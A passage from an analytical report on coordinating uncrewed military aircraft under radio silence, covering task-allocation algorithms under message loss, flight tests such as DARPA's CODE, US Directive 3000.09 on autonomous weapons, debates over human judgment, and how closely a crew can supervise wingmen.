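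One fix is to score every task as if the aircraft were flying to it directly from its starting point. This stops the cycle, but the scores no longer reflect the advantage of giving neighbouring tasks to one aircraft. Johnson and colleagues instead adjust the bids that aircraft share so that they never appear to rise as a bundle grows, while each aircraft still uses the true values to choose its tasks. They proved that this version always converges if the scoring involves no randomness.

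Local agreement suits poor networks. Some auctions make the whole team agree on each task before moving to the next. The number of rounds is then roughly the number of tasks multiplied by the number of relays a message needs to cross the group, so ten tasks and three relays would take about 30 rounds. If the network splits, a method that requires everyone's agreement may wait forever. The bundle algorithm settles conflicts between neighbours and can carry on in each half, although the halves may then do some of the same tasks.

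### What message loss does

*Decentralized Task Allocation in Lossy Networks* (2019) reports that a version of the bundle algorithm for aircraft that don't act in step departed from its theoretical behaviour under realistic network conditions. A newer comparison, Lott and Honary's *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* (2026), gives an idea of how serious the problem is. It simulated four robots that had to visit ten known targets on a grid. In one part of the study, the robots had to agree on a complete division of the targets before moving. A division counted as stable if it gave every target to exactly one robot and then stayed unchanged for more than ten further rounds. The table shows results from 100 attempts.

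| Method | Stable, no loss | Complete at some point, half of messages lost | Stable, half of messages lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bundle auction (ACBBA) | 98 | 35 | 9 |
| Claims ranked by effect on route cost (PI) | 70 | 18 | 3 |
| Evolving and sharing whole-team plans (DGA) | 100 | 5 | 4 |
| Predicting teammates, then exchanging plans (HIPC) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Pure inference (DMCHBA) | 100 | 100 | 100 |

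The perfect score for pure inference is weak evidence of its robustness. All the robots started with the same correct data and stood still, and message loss could not affect the method because it sends no messages about assignments. The result for HIPC is more informative because HIPC does exchange plans, though its predictions also benefited from the shared data.

Coordinating during a mission was a harder test, because the robots had to learn each other's positions and finished targets over the poor network. Averaged over 24 degraded conditions, robots using pure inference made 1.7 duplicate visits per mission, against about 1.35 with HIPC. Pure inference still did well on speed, as the longest route travelled by any robot averaged 24.8 steps, compared with 26.9 for the bundle auction. It also used the fewest messages, though the robots still broadcast about 2.1 for every step the team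 moved, against 3.7 with the bundle auction. Inference removes the need for bids, but the robots must still report their positions and finished targets, which complete radio silence would prevent. The simulation also made the task easier by always delivering collision-avoidance messages.

Message loss also changes the best settings for an auction. *Bundle Length Tradeoffs in Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communications* (Lott and Honary, 2026) found that with perfect links, the bundle auction needed the least total travel when robots could claim up to 12 tasks each. When a quarter of messages were lost, a limit of two was best, and keeping the limit at 12 added 14 per cent to total travel and 30 per cent to the longest route. Lott and Honary suggest that long bundles leave more outdated claims unresolved when messages disappear. HIPC, however, still did best with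 long bundles. An auction tuned over good links may therefore have the wrong settings for flight under jamming.

### When one aircraft learns something

In the earlier example, the software on A and B inferred that A should do task 1 and B task 2. After the aircraft go silent, only A receives an update that puts its cost for task 1 at 20, perhaps because a storm has moved across its route. By A's figures, the total cost is now 31 for the original division and 27 for a swap. A's software infers that the two will swap, so A heads for task 2. B still has the old figures, so it also goes to task 2, and neither aircraft does task 1.

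Each program has calculated correctly from its own data, but A's software wrongly assumes that B has the same data. The failure would not be apparent from the fuel figures, because the two aircraft together use only 23 units, less than any plan that completes both tasks. If the task leaves a visible trace, such as a dropped supply crate, the second aircraft to arrive could notice it and go on to task 1, but taking a photograph leaves no trace.

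| Remedy | Result | Fuel |
|---|---|---|
| None | Task 1 undone | 23 |
| One short message, which arrives | Both tasks done | 27 |
| One short message, which B never receives | Task 1 undone | 23 |
| A may not change tasks on private information | Both tasks done | 31 |
| Scheduled exchange, which works | Both tasks done | 27 to 31, depending on how soon it comes |

A single message is cheap and gives the best result when it arrives. If it has an 80 per cent chance of arriving and A swaps regardless, task 1 goes undone one time in five. Whether that is acceptable depends on the value of the task. If V is the cost of leaving a task undone, in the same fuel units, the expected cost is

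$$0.8 \times 27 + 0.2 \times (23 + V) = 26.2 + 0.2V$$

That is below 31, the figure for keeping to the old plan, only when V is less than 24. Sending three copies, each with an independent 80 per cent chance of arriving, raises the limit on V to about 500 but gives an interceptor three transmissions to detect.

Asking B to acknowledge A's message helps only slightly. Suppose A swaps only if it receives B's reply, and B swaps as soon as it has replied. If A's message is lost, both keep to the old plan and complete both tasks. But if the reply is lost, B goes to task 1 while A is still heading there, and nobody does task 2. This happens 16 per cent of the time, compared with the original 20. Adding a reply to the reply doesn't solve the problem, because the last message can always be lost.

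The rule against acting on private information needs no transmission, but here it uses four more units of fuel than a successful swap. The rule should apply only to the division of tasks, because A must still be free to steer around the storm. Each aircraft's software therefore has to keep one set of data for dividing the tasks, which changes only when the whole group can change it, and another for flying its own route. The rule fails when A can no longer do task 1 at all, and a message is then most valuable, because B has no other way of knowing that it should take over.

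With a scheduled exchange, A keeps to the old plan until an agreed time, when both aircraft exchange new information and recalculate. If exchanges are ten minutes apart, an aircraft flying at 200 metres a second could cover 120 km in the wrong direction before the next one. To save transmission time, each aircraft can first send a short number calculated from its copy of the shared data. If the numbers match, the aircraft have nothing more to send. If the numbers differ, the data have diverged, and the aircraft can keep to the last plan they had in common until they have exchanged the details. The last confirmation can still get lost.

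The best default for a silent group is probably the rule, with planned exchanges to correct the shared data and unscheduled messages only when an aircraft cannot do its task. HIPC adds a useful check: if a teammate's reported plan repeatedly differs from the prediction, the software temporarily stops predicting that teammate's plan and relies on what the teammate has claimed.

### Message age and fixed leaders in civil traffic

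Some of the better evidence on these remedies comes from civil air traffic, where aircraft cooperate and don't need to conceal themselves. Sabet (2026), in *Intent-First Aerial V2V for Tactical Coordination and Separation*, studied messages between drones in crowded city airspace, using six airborne radios and a much larger simulation. Each drone broadcasts its position and short-term plan ten times a second, and sends extra messages to agree on matters such as who gives way. These agreements expire quickly, so drones don't keep relying on an outdated one when a message is lost.

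In the worst network setting, only 6 per cent of packets were lost, but the one-way delay was 250 milliseconds. Messages had to arrive within 250 milliseconds to be useful, and at 50 drones per square kilometre about 76 per cent missed that deadline. Almost none missed it when the delay was 120 milliseconds. The difference is so large partly because the longer delay was set equal to the deadline. Even so, an operator who monitored only packet loss would have thought this link was in good condition.

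When messages grow old, Sabet's software assumes more uncertainty about where neighbours are, relies on fewer of them and prepares to use last-resort collision avoidance. This reduces the number of completed flights, which at 150 drones per square kilometre fell from 853 an hour in the best network setting to 507 in the worst. A system that replanned flights centrally, without these messages, completed 1,152 and 840 respectively, though it kept drones waiting for more than two minutes on average. At 50 drones per square kilometre, when news of airspace changes was delayed, the drones that exchanged messages completed 1,960 to 2,660 flights an hour, against 1,060 to 1,290 for the central system. Military groups are much more thinly spread, so the traffic figures don't apply to them, and strict emissions control would rule out ten broadcasts a second. Expiry times for agreements would work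 just as well for a military group.

Airliners have long used a convention that needs far less communication. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes how TCAS, the system that large airliners must carry, and its successor ACAS X coordinate two aircraft on a collision course. Every aircraft's transponder has an identifying number, and the aircraft with the lower number chooses its manoeuvre first. It sends the other a message such as "Do Not Climb", and the other can then choose any manoeuvre that obeys the message.

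In principle, the two aircraft could find a better pair of manoeuvres by sharing all their sensor data and planning together. According to Katz and colleagues, that takes more communication and computing, and it works poorly when the data are very uncertain. Simulations suggest that TCAS reduces the risk of collision about eightfold when one aircraft has it, and about 62-fold when both have it and follow its advice. Some of the additional reduction would come from two aircraft moving apart instead of one.

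This convention is harder to apply to turns than to climbs and descents. If one aircraft climbs, the other should always descend. Two aircraft should turn in opposite directions when one is overtaking the other, and in the same direction when they meet head-on. The best choice is less clear when their paths cross. The ACAS X version for large drones looks up the right message in a table that engineers calculated beforehand. The convention also depends on both crews following it. In the 2002 collision over Überlingen in Germany, the pilots of one aircraft followed an air traffic controller whose instructions contradicted TCAS.

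In the invented case, A and B would not need to negotiate if they had a fixed leader. If A leads because it has the lower number, it sends "not task 2" and B works out the rest. That message could still be lost, so A would need the same repeats or default rule as before.

### Flight tests from CODE to uncrewed wingmen

DARPA's Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE) programme tried to bring such coordination to existing military drones. According to the agency's programme page, *CODE*, the aircraft would recommend joint actions for one human supervisor to approve or reject, and the software would tolerate low-bandwidth and interrupted links.

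DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) announced the first major CODE results. Shephard Media's *CODE demos autonomy and collaboration* reports that the tests lasted three weeks at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona and used up to six real aircraft and 24 simulated ones. A human commander gave the group its objectives, and the aircraft then searched for and engaged planned and unexpected targets protected by simulated air defences. The scenarios denied the aircraft communications and GPS. When links to the commander failed, the aircraft continued with the mission plan.

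The final demonstration followed in February 2019, again at Yuma. DARPA (2019) describes four runs with six real RQ-23 Tigershark drones and up to 14 simulated aircraft. Communications were offline and GPS was unavailable. A simulation network run by the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory supplied the threats and their effects. The drones could share information and respond to targets and threats as they appeared, instead of falling back on scripts when they lost contact. The Tigersharks had about a tenth of the speed and performance of the aircraft DARPA intended the software for. The software then passed to the US Navy.

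The tests showed that the software could run on real aircraft and keep a mixed group working without a commander's instructions. Neither account reports how often missions succeeded, how many messages the aircraft sent, or how often two of them went after the same target. They also don't separate the loss of the link to the commander from the loss of links between the aircraft. The difference matters because aircraft need to exchange messages to run an auction, and otherwise have to rely on inference or a fixed plan. CODE is therefore good evidence that aircraft can coordinate without headquarters, but weak evidence that they can do so when they can't exchange messages.

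Another DARPA programme, Distributed Battle Management, dealt with the shared data. BAE Systems developed software for it that helps pilots and operators manage mixed groups of crewed and uncrewed aircraft. The system took part in seven live flights during an 11-day test, some of which included simulated runs, according to Intelligence Community News' *BAE conducts flight tests of semi-autonomous software with DARPA, AFRL*. One part of the software planned and adapted the mission, and another combined raw data from several aircraft into a common picture. Aircraft could exchange roles, and when a link returned, the software compressed the waiting data and sent the most important first. This addresses the weakness that A and B exposed, but the account comes from BAE and doesn't report how much the aircraft's pictures differed during outages or how quickly they matched again.

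The formation flight of uncrewed wingmen that Stassis reported in November 2026 took place on 26 October. Shield AI's Hivemind software flew the aircraft, but the company didn't specify how many took part or which models, according to UA.News' *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time*, which mentions no jamming. The company told reporters that this test was separate from the F-22 flight, according to Defense Daily's *Hivemind Enabled Drone Teaming for USAF CCA Last Month, Shield AI Says*. These aircraft are much closer to operational use than the Tigersharks were. They must coordinate continuously to hold formation and carry out joint tactics, but the public accounts don't explain whether they used a leader, bids or inference, or what they would have done if the links between them had failed.

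## Decisions that stay with people

A group of aircraft under radio silence can agree on which one photographs which bridge but still have no rule for what to do when one reaches a border, gets down to its fuel reserve, or finds a target that nobody approved. Some of these decisions are reserved for people by law or written policy, and others by custom. For uncrewed wingmen, it is not settled who makes several of them.

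### What a mistake costs

Software can safely take a decision when mistakes are cheap, or when somebody will notice them in time to put them right. If p is the chance of an error, r the chance that someone corrects it before it does harm, and C its cost, the expected loss is

$$p \times (1-r) \times C$$

Suppose software picks a poor course 5 per cent of the time, a poor course adds 40 km, and the crew corrects nine errors in ten. The expected loss is 0.2 km per decision, far too little to justify a radio message. If an error were instead a thousand times as harmful and nobody could reverse it, the software could err only once in 200,000 decisions to keep the expected loss equivalent to 0.2 km.

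Radio silence lowers r for every decision. With nobody watching, the expected loss from poor courses rises tenfold, to 2 km. That is still tolerable, but a commander who would only just delegate a riskier decision in contact may have good reason to withhold it out of contact. The bridge order instead gave the software more authority after contact ended, because waiting for a person would have caused a greater loss. Which effect is larger depends on the decision.

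The table sorts the main decisions for US military aircraft. "Rule" means law, regulation or written policy, "custom" means usual practice, and "unsettled" means there is no established public rule or practice.

| Decision | Can anyone undo a mistake? | Crew aboard | Crew at a remote station | Crew directing from another aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight path | Usually, by turning back | Rule: pilot in command | Rule: pilot in contact, loaded script afterwards | Custom: pilot sets the task, software flies it |
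| Diversion | Until the fuel for the alternative is gone | Rule: pilot in command | Rule: pilot in contact, loaded script afterwards | Unsettled |
| Using the fuel reserve | No | Rule: fixed minimum, pilot answers for it | Rule: fixed minimum, planners allow for it | Unsettled |
| Risk to people aboard | No | Rule: commander sets the limit, pilot decides within it | Nobody is aboard | Rule for the fighter; unsettled for danger the wingman adds |
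| Crossing a border | No | Rule: governments | Rule: governments | Rule: governments |
| Breaking radio silence | No | Rule: commander's plan; custom: distress calls | Rule: commander's plan; unsettled for automatic signals | Rule for the fighter; unsettled for the wingman |
| Abandoning the mission | Sometimes, by flying it again | Rule: headquarters; custom: pilot, for safety | Rule: headquarters or crew, loaded script afterwards | Custom: pilot in contact; unsettled afterwards |
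| Target selection | Until weapon release | Rule: a person, unless an exception or senior approval applies | The same | The same |
| Weapon release | Rarely | Custom: crew, within the rules of engagement | Custom: crew, within the rules of engagement | Custom: pilot, within the rules of engagement |

When a crew is aboard, the pilot in command makes most of these decisions. International civil rules give that pilot the final say over the aircraft, even when someone or something else is handling the controls, and air forces follow much the same principle within the limits of their orders. Software may propose a diversion, but the pilot is responsible for the decision to accept it. A remote pilot has similar authority while the link works. After it fails, the aircraft acts on decisions that planners made before take-off, when they did not know what would happen.

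Governments, rather than aircrews, decide whether a military aircraft may cross a border. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, it may not fly over another country without permission, which governments have to arrange. Route-planning software should therefore treat a border as a fixed limit, never as a penalty to weigh against distance. In 2009, after losing control of a Reaper over Afghanistan, the US Air Force shot at it rather than let it leave the country.

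The gaps are largest for uncrewed wingmen. If the fighter turns back with engine trouble or is shot down, the wingman could return to base, carry on, or pass to another pilot's control. Each choice suits some missions and would be disastrous in others. A wingman that diverts because it is low on fuel may also leave the fighter without protection that its pilot was counting on. Software that scores only the wingman's route will miss this risk to the pilot's life.

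### Directive 3000.09 in two versions

The most detailed written rules concern weapons. The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2012 and replaced it with a new version in 2023. In both versions, a weapon system counts as autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can choose targets and attack them with no more input from an operator. A semi-autonomous system is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

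The 2023 definition of target selection is identifying a particular target or group of targets for attack. The 2012 definition was determining that a target "is to be engaged", which sounds more like a decision and less like recognition.

Both versions require a person to select the targets. The software of a semi-autonomous weapon may find and track possible targets, rank those the person has selected, and choose when to fire. A pilot who picks a target and lets the aircraft time the shot has therefore complied, even though release is the irreversible step.

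Practice is often stricter. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026), Anduril's Altius drones can carry out a whole mission cycle by themselves, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to make the final decision on whether to attack. This restriction comes from the system's design and operating procedures, and a customer could relax it without replacing the drone.

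The 2012 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 included a sentence requiring semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that, if communications degraded or failed, they would not select and engage any target that an authorised person had not already selected. The 2023 version has no such sentence. Human Rights Watch compared the two texts closely and objected to several deletions, but did not list this one. When the 2023 version was released, Breaking Defense quoted a description of the rewrite as "not a major policy change".

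### An aircraft that changes mode

If an armed wingman attacks only the targets the fighter pilot selects when the link is working, its treatment under the directive depends on what it does when the link fails.

| After losing its link, the aircraft | 2012 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks only targets the pilot had already selected | Ordinary approval | Ordinary approval |
| Selects new targets, as its designers intended | Senior review | Senior review |
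| Selects new targets because of a fault | Breach of the lost-link rule | General duty to minimise failures |
| Shoots down missiles aimed at itself | Senior review | Ordinary approval if an operator can intervene; otherwise doubtful |
| Carries no weapons and picks its own route | Outside the directive | Outside the directive |

The second row shows that the deletion changed less than it seems to. The 2012 sentence was a condition for using the ordinary approval process, so designers who wanted an aircraft to select new targets in silence could still ask for senior review. The 2023 version has a similar effect because it counts a weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes as an autonomous weapon, which includes an aircraft that becomes autonomous only under jamming. Unless an exception applies, three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development and again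 before fielding.

The deletion matters more when something goes wrong. The 2012 version prohibited an aircraft from choosing targets after a link failure, whether or not its designers had intended it to. The Department of Defense now lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure, and asks for the risk of unintended attacks to be reduced to "acceptable levels". Acceptability is a matter of degree, so an engineer would find the old rule much easier to test against. The rule may have been deleted because it seemed to repeat the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon.

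Since 2012, operator-supervised autonomous weapons have been exempt from senior review when they defend crewed platforms or installations with people in them against sudden or overwhelming attack. The 2023 version of the rules added the defence of remotely piloted and autonomous vehicles on operations, provided the targets are objects such as missiles. An operator-supervised weapon is one designed so that an operator can step in and stop an engagement, which is impossible when jamming cuts the link. A manufacturer might argue that the weapon still qualifies because its design provides for supervision and the enemy has only interrupted it. The exception would then cover a weapon that nobody is supervising.

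Exemption from senior review also depends on intention. A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt only if it has no mode in which it is "intended to function as an autonomous weapon system". A wingman might therefore be exempt even if it contains target-selection software that its air force has promised never to switch on. Commanders may not later use or modify it as an autonomous weapon without specific approval. That safeguard is real, but it depends on people obeying an order, and the aircraft would behave the same whatever its air force intended until someone changed a setting.

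The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive senior review in cases of urgent military need. The 2012 version did not allow the legal review to be waived. The 2023 waiver clause has no such exception, although another paragraph still requires the services to review the legality of every such weapon. The defence act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver in writing within 30 days (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, 2026). There is little public record of the senior reviews. Human Rights Watch cites a Pentagon spokesperson who said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through one.

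Unarmed platforms fall outside both versions, however autonomous they are. The aircraft in the bridge order could reroute, skip a bridge or fly home without raising any question under Directive 3000.09, and the same applies to an unarmed tanker. This exclusion is sensible for routing but harder to defend when an unarmed aircraft finds the targets that an armed one attacks. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, argues that the definition should cover any software that selects targets and directs force, as well as the drone or missile that carries out the attack. The present definition arguably covers the combination already if the armed aircraft accepts whatever the software sends it, with no person in between, but CSIS's change would make that explicit.

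### When no operator can be reached

Under the 2023 version, a weapon must complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing". The 2012 version covered only time and required the weapon to "seek" input rather than "obtain" it. An aircraft that requests input through heavy jamming and gets no reply has not obtained it, so it must end the engagement.

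Suppose a pilot approves an attack on a particular radar vehicle inside a marked area that must be over by 14:30. The link fails at 14:10, and a headwind delays the aircraft. If its missile takes 40 seconds to arrive, the aircraft must release it by 14:29:20. Software that compares only the release time with the deadline would allow a release at 14:29:50, and the missile would hit at 14:30:30, after the approval had expired.

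The area limit has a similar problem if jamming also disrupts satellite navigation. If an aircraft's position error grows by 1 km every ten minutes, it reaches 3 km after half an hour. The aircraft can then no longer confirm that a vehicle 3 km inside the boundary is really inside it, though its estimated position may look accurate. To comply with the limit, the software has to track its margin of error and abort when the boundary falls within that margin.

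An opponent can exploit this rule by jamming the link and delaying the aircraft until the approval lapses. A commander can reduce this risk by setting wider limits at the start, but the person approving the attack must then judge a longer period and a larger area in advance. The duty to terminate also does not help with a missile that nobody can steer away after launch, because the last chance to terminate comes before release.

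### A tank formation that scatters

The 2023 version defines "specific target group", a term that the 2012 version used without defining. It means a discrete group, such as "a particular formation of enemy tanks". Choosing a general class or type of target, such as any tank of a given model, does not count as selecting a specific target group.

Just Security applies the definition to a drone swarm. A reconnaissance aircraft finds a tank formation, a brigade launches the swarm 20 minutes later, and by the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is unclear whether the drones may search for the individual tanks, even inside the area the brigade approved. It is also unclear whether the commander who approved the original target is responsible if the drones attack unlawfully.

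Suppose a person approved an attack on a formation of 12 tanks, and six others that nobody approved are now in the same area. All 18 may be lawful targets. If the software recognises tanks but cannot tell one from another, each tank it finds has a one-in-three chance of being outside the approved group. If it attacks three, the chance that all three were approved is about 27 per cent.

How the drones find the tanks again therefore matters more than how far the tanks have moved. If a sensor has followed each vehicle since the approval, the 12 are still the particular tanks that someone selected, even if the group has spread out. If the drones lost track of them and are now searching by type, they are attacking a general class of target inside a boundary, which the definition excludes. A careful approval would state which of these cases it covers and for how long. If it doesn't, the safest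 reading is that drones out of contact should leave alone any tank they have lost track of, because attacking it would make them autonomous weapons that may not have been through senior review.

Continuous tracking shows only that a tank is still one of the 12 the commander selected. Attacking it may have become unlawful if it has since parked beside a clinic or its crew has climbed out to surrender.

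### Judgment before launch

The law of war puts three duties on people who plan or decide on attacks. Distinction requires them to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Precaution requires them to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means that reduce civilian harm, and to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions details these duties. The United States has not ratified it but accepts the core of all three duties.

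Software can contribute most to distinction, at least where the targets look unlike anything civilian. Proportionality is harder because it requires comparing lives with military advantage, which depends on the rest of the campaign, and an aircraft under radio silence may have received no updates on the campaign for hours. The duty to cancel an attack raises the most direct problem for an aircraft out of contact. If only the aircraft's sensors can detect that civilians have arrived, the person responsible for cancelling doesn't know, and the software may not identify the sensor data as a reason to cancel.

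US policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In 2016 the US mission to the United Nations called the phrase deliberately flexible, because the right level varies with the situation. Michael Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argues that people can exercise this judgment before launch. His Pentagon office rewrote the policy directive for 2023 and deliberately left out the words "human in the loop". The directive requires someone to make an informed decision before force is used and to remain accountable for it.

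Horowitz's first example is the Phalanx, a gun that has defended US Navy ships since 1980. An operator switches it to an automatic mode when too many missiles approach for a person to handle. The second is a future air-to-air missile with a smarter seeker. An operator launches it and, as with many missiles today, cannot call it back. The third, which Horowitz calls a harder case, is a second-generation uncrewed wingman that has passed its tests and is authorised to attack enemy bombers in an active war zone. When it identifies the bombers, it launches missiles. The commander who sent it exercised the judgment and is accountable for the result. In the current programme, a human pilot flying with the wingmen still oversees the use of force.

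Kelley Sayler, an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, reads the phrase similarly, according to Basumallik and colleagues. On this reading, a person has to be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and may then let it operate by itself.

Opponents hold that the judgment has to cover the circumstances at the time of the attack. Human Rights Watch wants a ban on weapons that select and engage targets without "meaningful human control", and on all autonomous weapons that target people. It prefers the word "control" because it includes the act that stops an attack as well as the thinking behind it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to set a legal minimum of human involvement. Its *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) makes the practical argument that lost communications are a main reason for wanting autonomous weapons, but that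 current AI is most dangerously fragile in those same conditions, when no human fail-safe is available.

Horowitz responds to the demand for control by arguing that many accepted weapons do not meet it. Nobody supervises an artillery shell, and a homing missile may be beyond recall for its whole flight. This is a good argument against requiring a person to watch every weapon until impact, but a less convincing defence of the wingman because of the time involved.

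Suppose an event that would change the decision, such as a refugee convoy joining a road, happens on average once every five hours. The chance of it happening is about 0.3 per cent within a minute of launch and 33 per cent within two hours. The situation a commander judges when launching a missile will therefore almost certainly still exist when the missile arrives. Sending out a wingman for two hours requires the commander to predict the situation, which they may do very well over open ocean but badly over a town.

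Horowitz accepts much of this. Horowitz's rule of thumb is that autonomous weapons are easier to justify on a "cleaner" battlefield, which favours attacks on ships and aircraft over attacks on individual people. Both sides could probably accept a missile that flies for one minute towards a warship far from shipping lanes. They disagree over whether having an accountable person is enough when that person could not have known the facts at the time of the attack. Accountability gives commanders a reason to be careful beforehand, but it does not protect a convoy that arrived after take-off. Judgment before launch is therefore adequate only as far as limits on time, area and type of target keep the situation predictable, and a long flight in radio silence makes all three limits less reliable.

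The record from actual wars is often unclear. Just Security describes a 2021 UN report on Libya, where Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones reportedly attacked convoys and retreating forces without a data connection to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones were fully autonomous, but the manufacturer disputes this. The drones' reported behavior is not enough to determine whether a person had selected the targets before the connection ended. The record is clearer for Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields in June 2025. Operators selected the final targets on their screens, and the drones could adjust their paths and continue after losing the signal.

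British policy rests on similar reasoning but sets a firmer limit. In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the Ministry of Defence required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. People can provide this by supervising the system in real time or by setting its operating limits beforehand. Britain rules out weapons without such involvement, whereas Directive 3000.09 prohibits no type of autonomous weapon and relies on review. The practical difference may be small for a wingman that changes mode when jammed. "Context-appropriate" is about as open to interpretation as the directive's "appropriate", and a British commander could still argue that tight limits on area, time and target amount to human involvement.

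### What changed in 2026

In April 2026, the Pentagon approved revised doctrine on how US forces choose targets, without announcing it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries a report by Bloomberg News, which obtained the document. The doctrine says that a person initiates actions in current systems, but it foresees systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems". These passages are in a chapter on the future, so they are better evidence of what planners expect than of what a wingman may do now. The doctrine also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not supply them.

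A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Directive 3000.09 does not require this, so the Pentagon could change the practice the official described without rewriting the directive. AI that only initiates actions under human monitoring would not help an aircraft under radio silence much, because monitoring needs a communications link.

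The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered an update to Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and a review every year after that. The memorandum directs agencies to adopt AI faster and remove unnecessary barriers to it. It also requires the AI they adopt to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. Nobody can monitor or correct an aircraft in complete radio silence. A strict reading of the definition would therefore rule out autonomous attacks by such an aircraft, while a looser one would count limits loaded before take-off as control. Small Wars Journal (2026) points out that the memorandum calls for "rigorous oversight" without specifying who would carry it out.

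A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth with six questions about the update, including how it would prevent attacks on friendly forces and protect civilians in host countries. In the letter he raised a danger often overlooked in the debate over human judgment. An enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing allied troops or civilians so that the host country withdraws American access to its bases or airspace. Cutting the communications link first would make this easier, since nobody could correct the weapon's mistake.

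The 90 days ended on 3 September. Three months later, the 2023 version was still the latest one publicly available. The Pentagon may have issued a new one without publishing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine, although by law it must brief Congress's defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive.

Congress may write parts of the policy into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" and "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Weapons would have to allow operator supervision, include ways to intervene or end an attack, and keep records of how they selected targets. The bill would also put the directive's review process into law and forbid using AI to decide on a nuclear launch.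 Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes a ban on applying lethal force without appropriate human judgment. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the text does not specify what that judgment would look like.

The committee took much of its language from the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), a bill by Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The bill would make it policy to use autonomy as much as practicable while providing "continuous and rigorous human oversight". Continuous oversight would be hard to provide for an aircraft that may be out of contact for two hours. If courts or Pentagon lawyers took "continuous" literally, a wingman could not attack anything on its own after losing its link. They might instead accept continuous oversight of the operation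 as a whole, which would leave the rules for the aircraft roughly as they are under the current directive.

Congress had not settled the bill by mid-November, when the law firm Greenberg Traurig summarised it in *Defense Readout* (2026). The House had passed its own version in July by 216 votes to 212. A Senate vote to begin debate had failed, and staff from both committees were negotiating a compromise. If Congress does not finish by 3 January 2027, both bills expire and the new Democratic majorities start again.

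International rules are further off. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that international forums still have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons, although governments have discussed them under a UN weapons convention for 13 years. According to Just Security, a group of government experts that has met since 2016 was still discussing draft text in 2025, with definitions among the unresolved issues. Human Rights Watch reported in 2023 that a majority of states supported a legally binding instrument combining prohibitions and regulations. The United States opposed negotiating new international law and argued for voluntary commitments, but its 2021 proposal for a code of conduct won little support.

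## How much a crew can supervise

Reserving a decision for a person helps only if that person has time to make it. A pilot directing uncrewed wingmen must also fly a fighter, and jamming or radio silence may leave only brief chances to communicate with them. The number of aircraft one crew can handle therefore depends largely on how closely it has to supervise each one.

### Approval, veto and goals

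A crew can approve each action before the software takes it, veto actions within a time limit, or set goals and leave the actions to the software.

| Form | What the link must carry | What the crew must do | If no message can arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | A proposal and an answer for every action | Decide every time | The action never happens |
| Veto | Every proposal, and an occasional veto | Look at every proposal before time runs out | The action goes ahead |
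| Goals only | A new order when the goals or limits change | Think ahead, then check occasionally | The software keeps to its last goals |

Engineers often call approval "in the loop" supervision. New Atlas' *Skunk Works makes history* contrasts it with "on the loop" supervision, in which the pilot manages the aircraft and can intervene if necessary. Approval quickly uses up the pilot's attention. If a wingman needs a decision every 30 seconds and each decision takes the pilot five seconds, one wingman takes up a sixth of the pilot's time and four take up two-thirds.

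The usefulness of a veto depends heavily on timing. Suppose a wingman announces a course change and allows 60 seconds for an objection, while the pilot can look at messages for only 30 seconds in every five minutes. The pilot will be able to look during the objection period in at most 30 per cent of cases. If the announcement and the veto each have an 80 per cent chance of arriving, the pilot can stop a bad course change in no more than about 19 per cent of cases.

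If a wingman announces an action and proceeds unless the pilot vetoes it, the software has full authority over that action when the link is down. It cannot distinguish a pilot who agreed from one who was busy, never received the announcement or sent a veto that got lost. Designers can fix part of this by starting the veto period only when the pilot's aircraft acknowledges the announcement. Without an acknowledgement, the wingman follows a default in its order, which might allow a new course but forbid it to leave its area. This fix needs an extra message, and under emissions control someone might detect even the announcement. Commanders would be wise to rely on a veto only for actions they would be willing to delegate outright.

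A crew aboard can approve or veto with a switch, whatever the state of the radio. Its limit is attention, and sometimes information.

### The fan-out estimate

Robotics researchers call the number of machines one person can direct the "fan-out". The usual estimate is:

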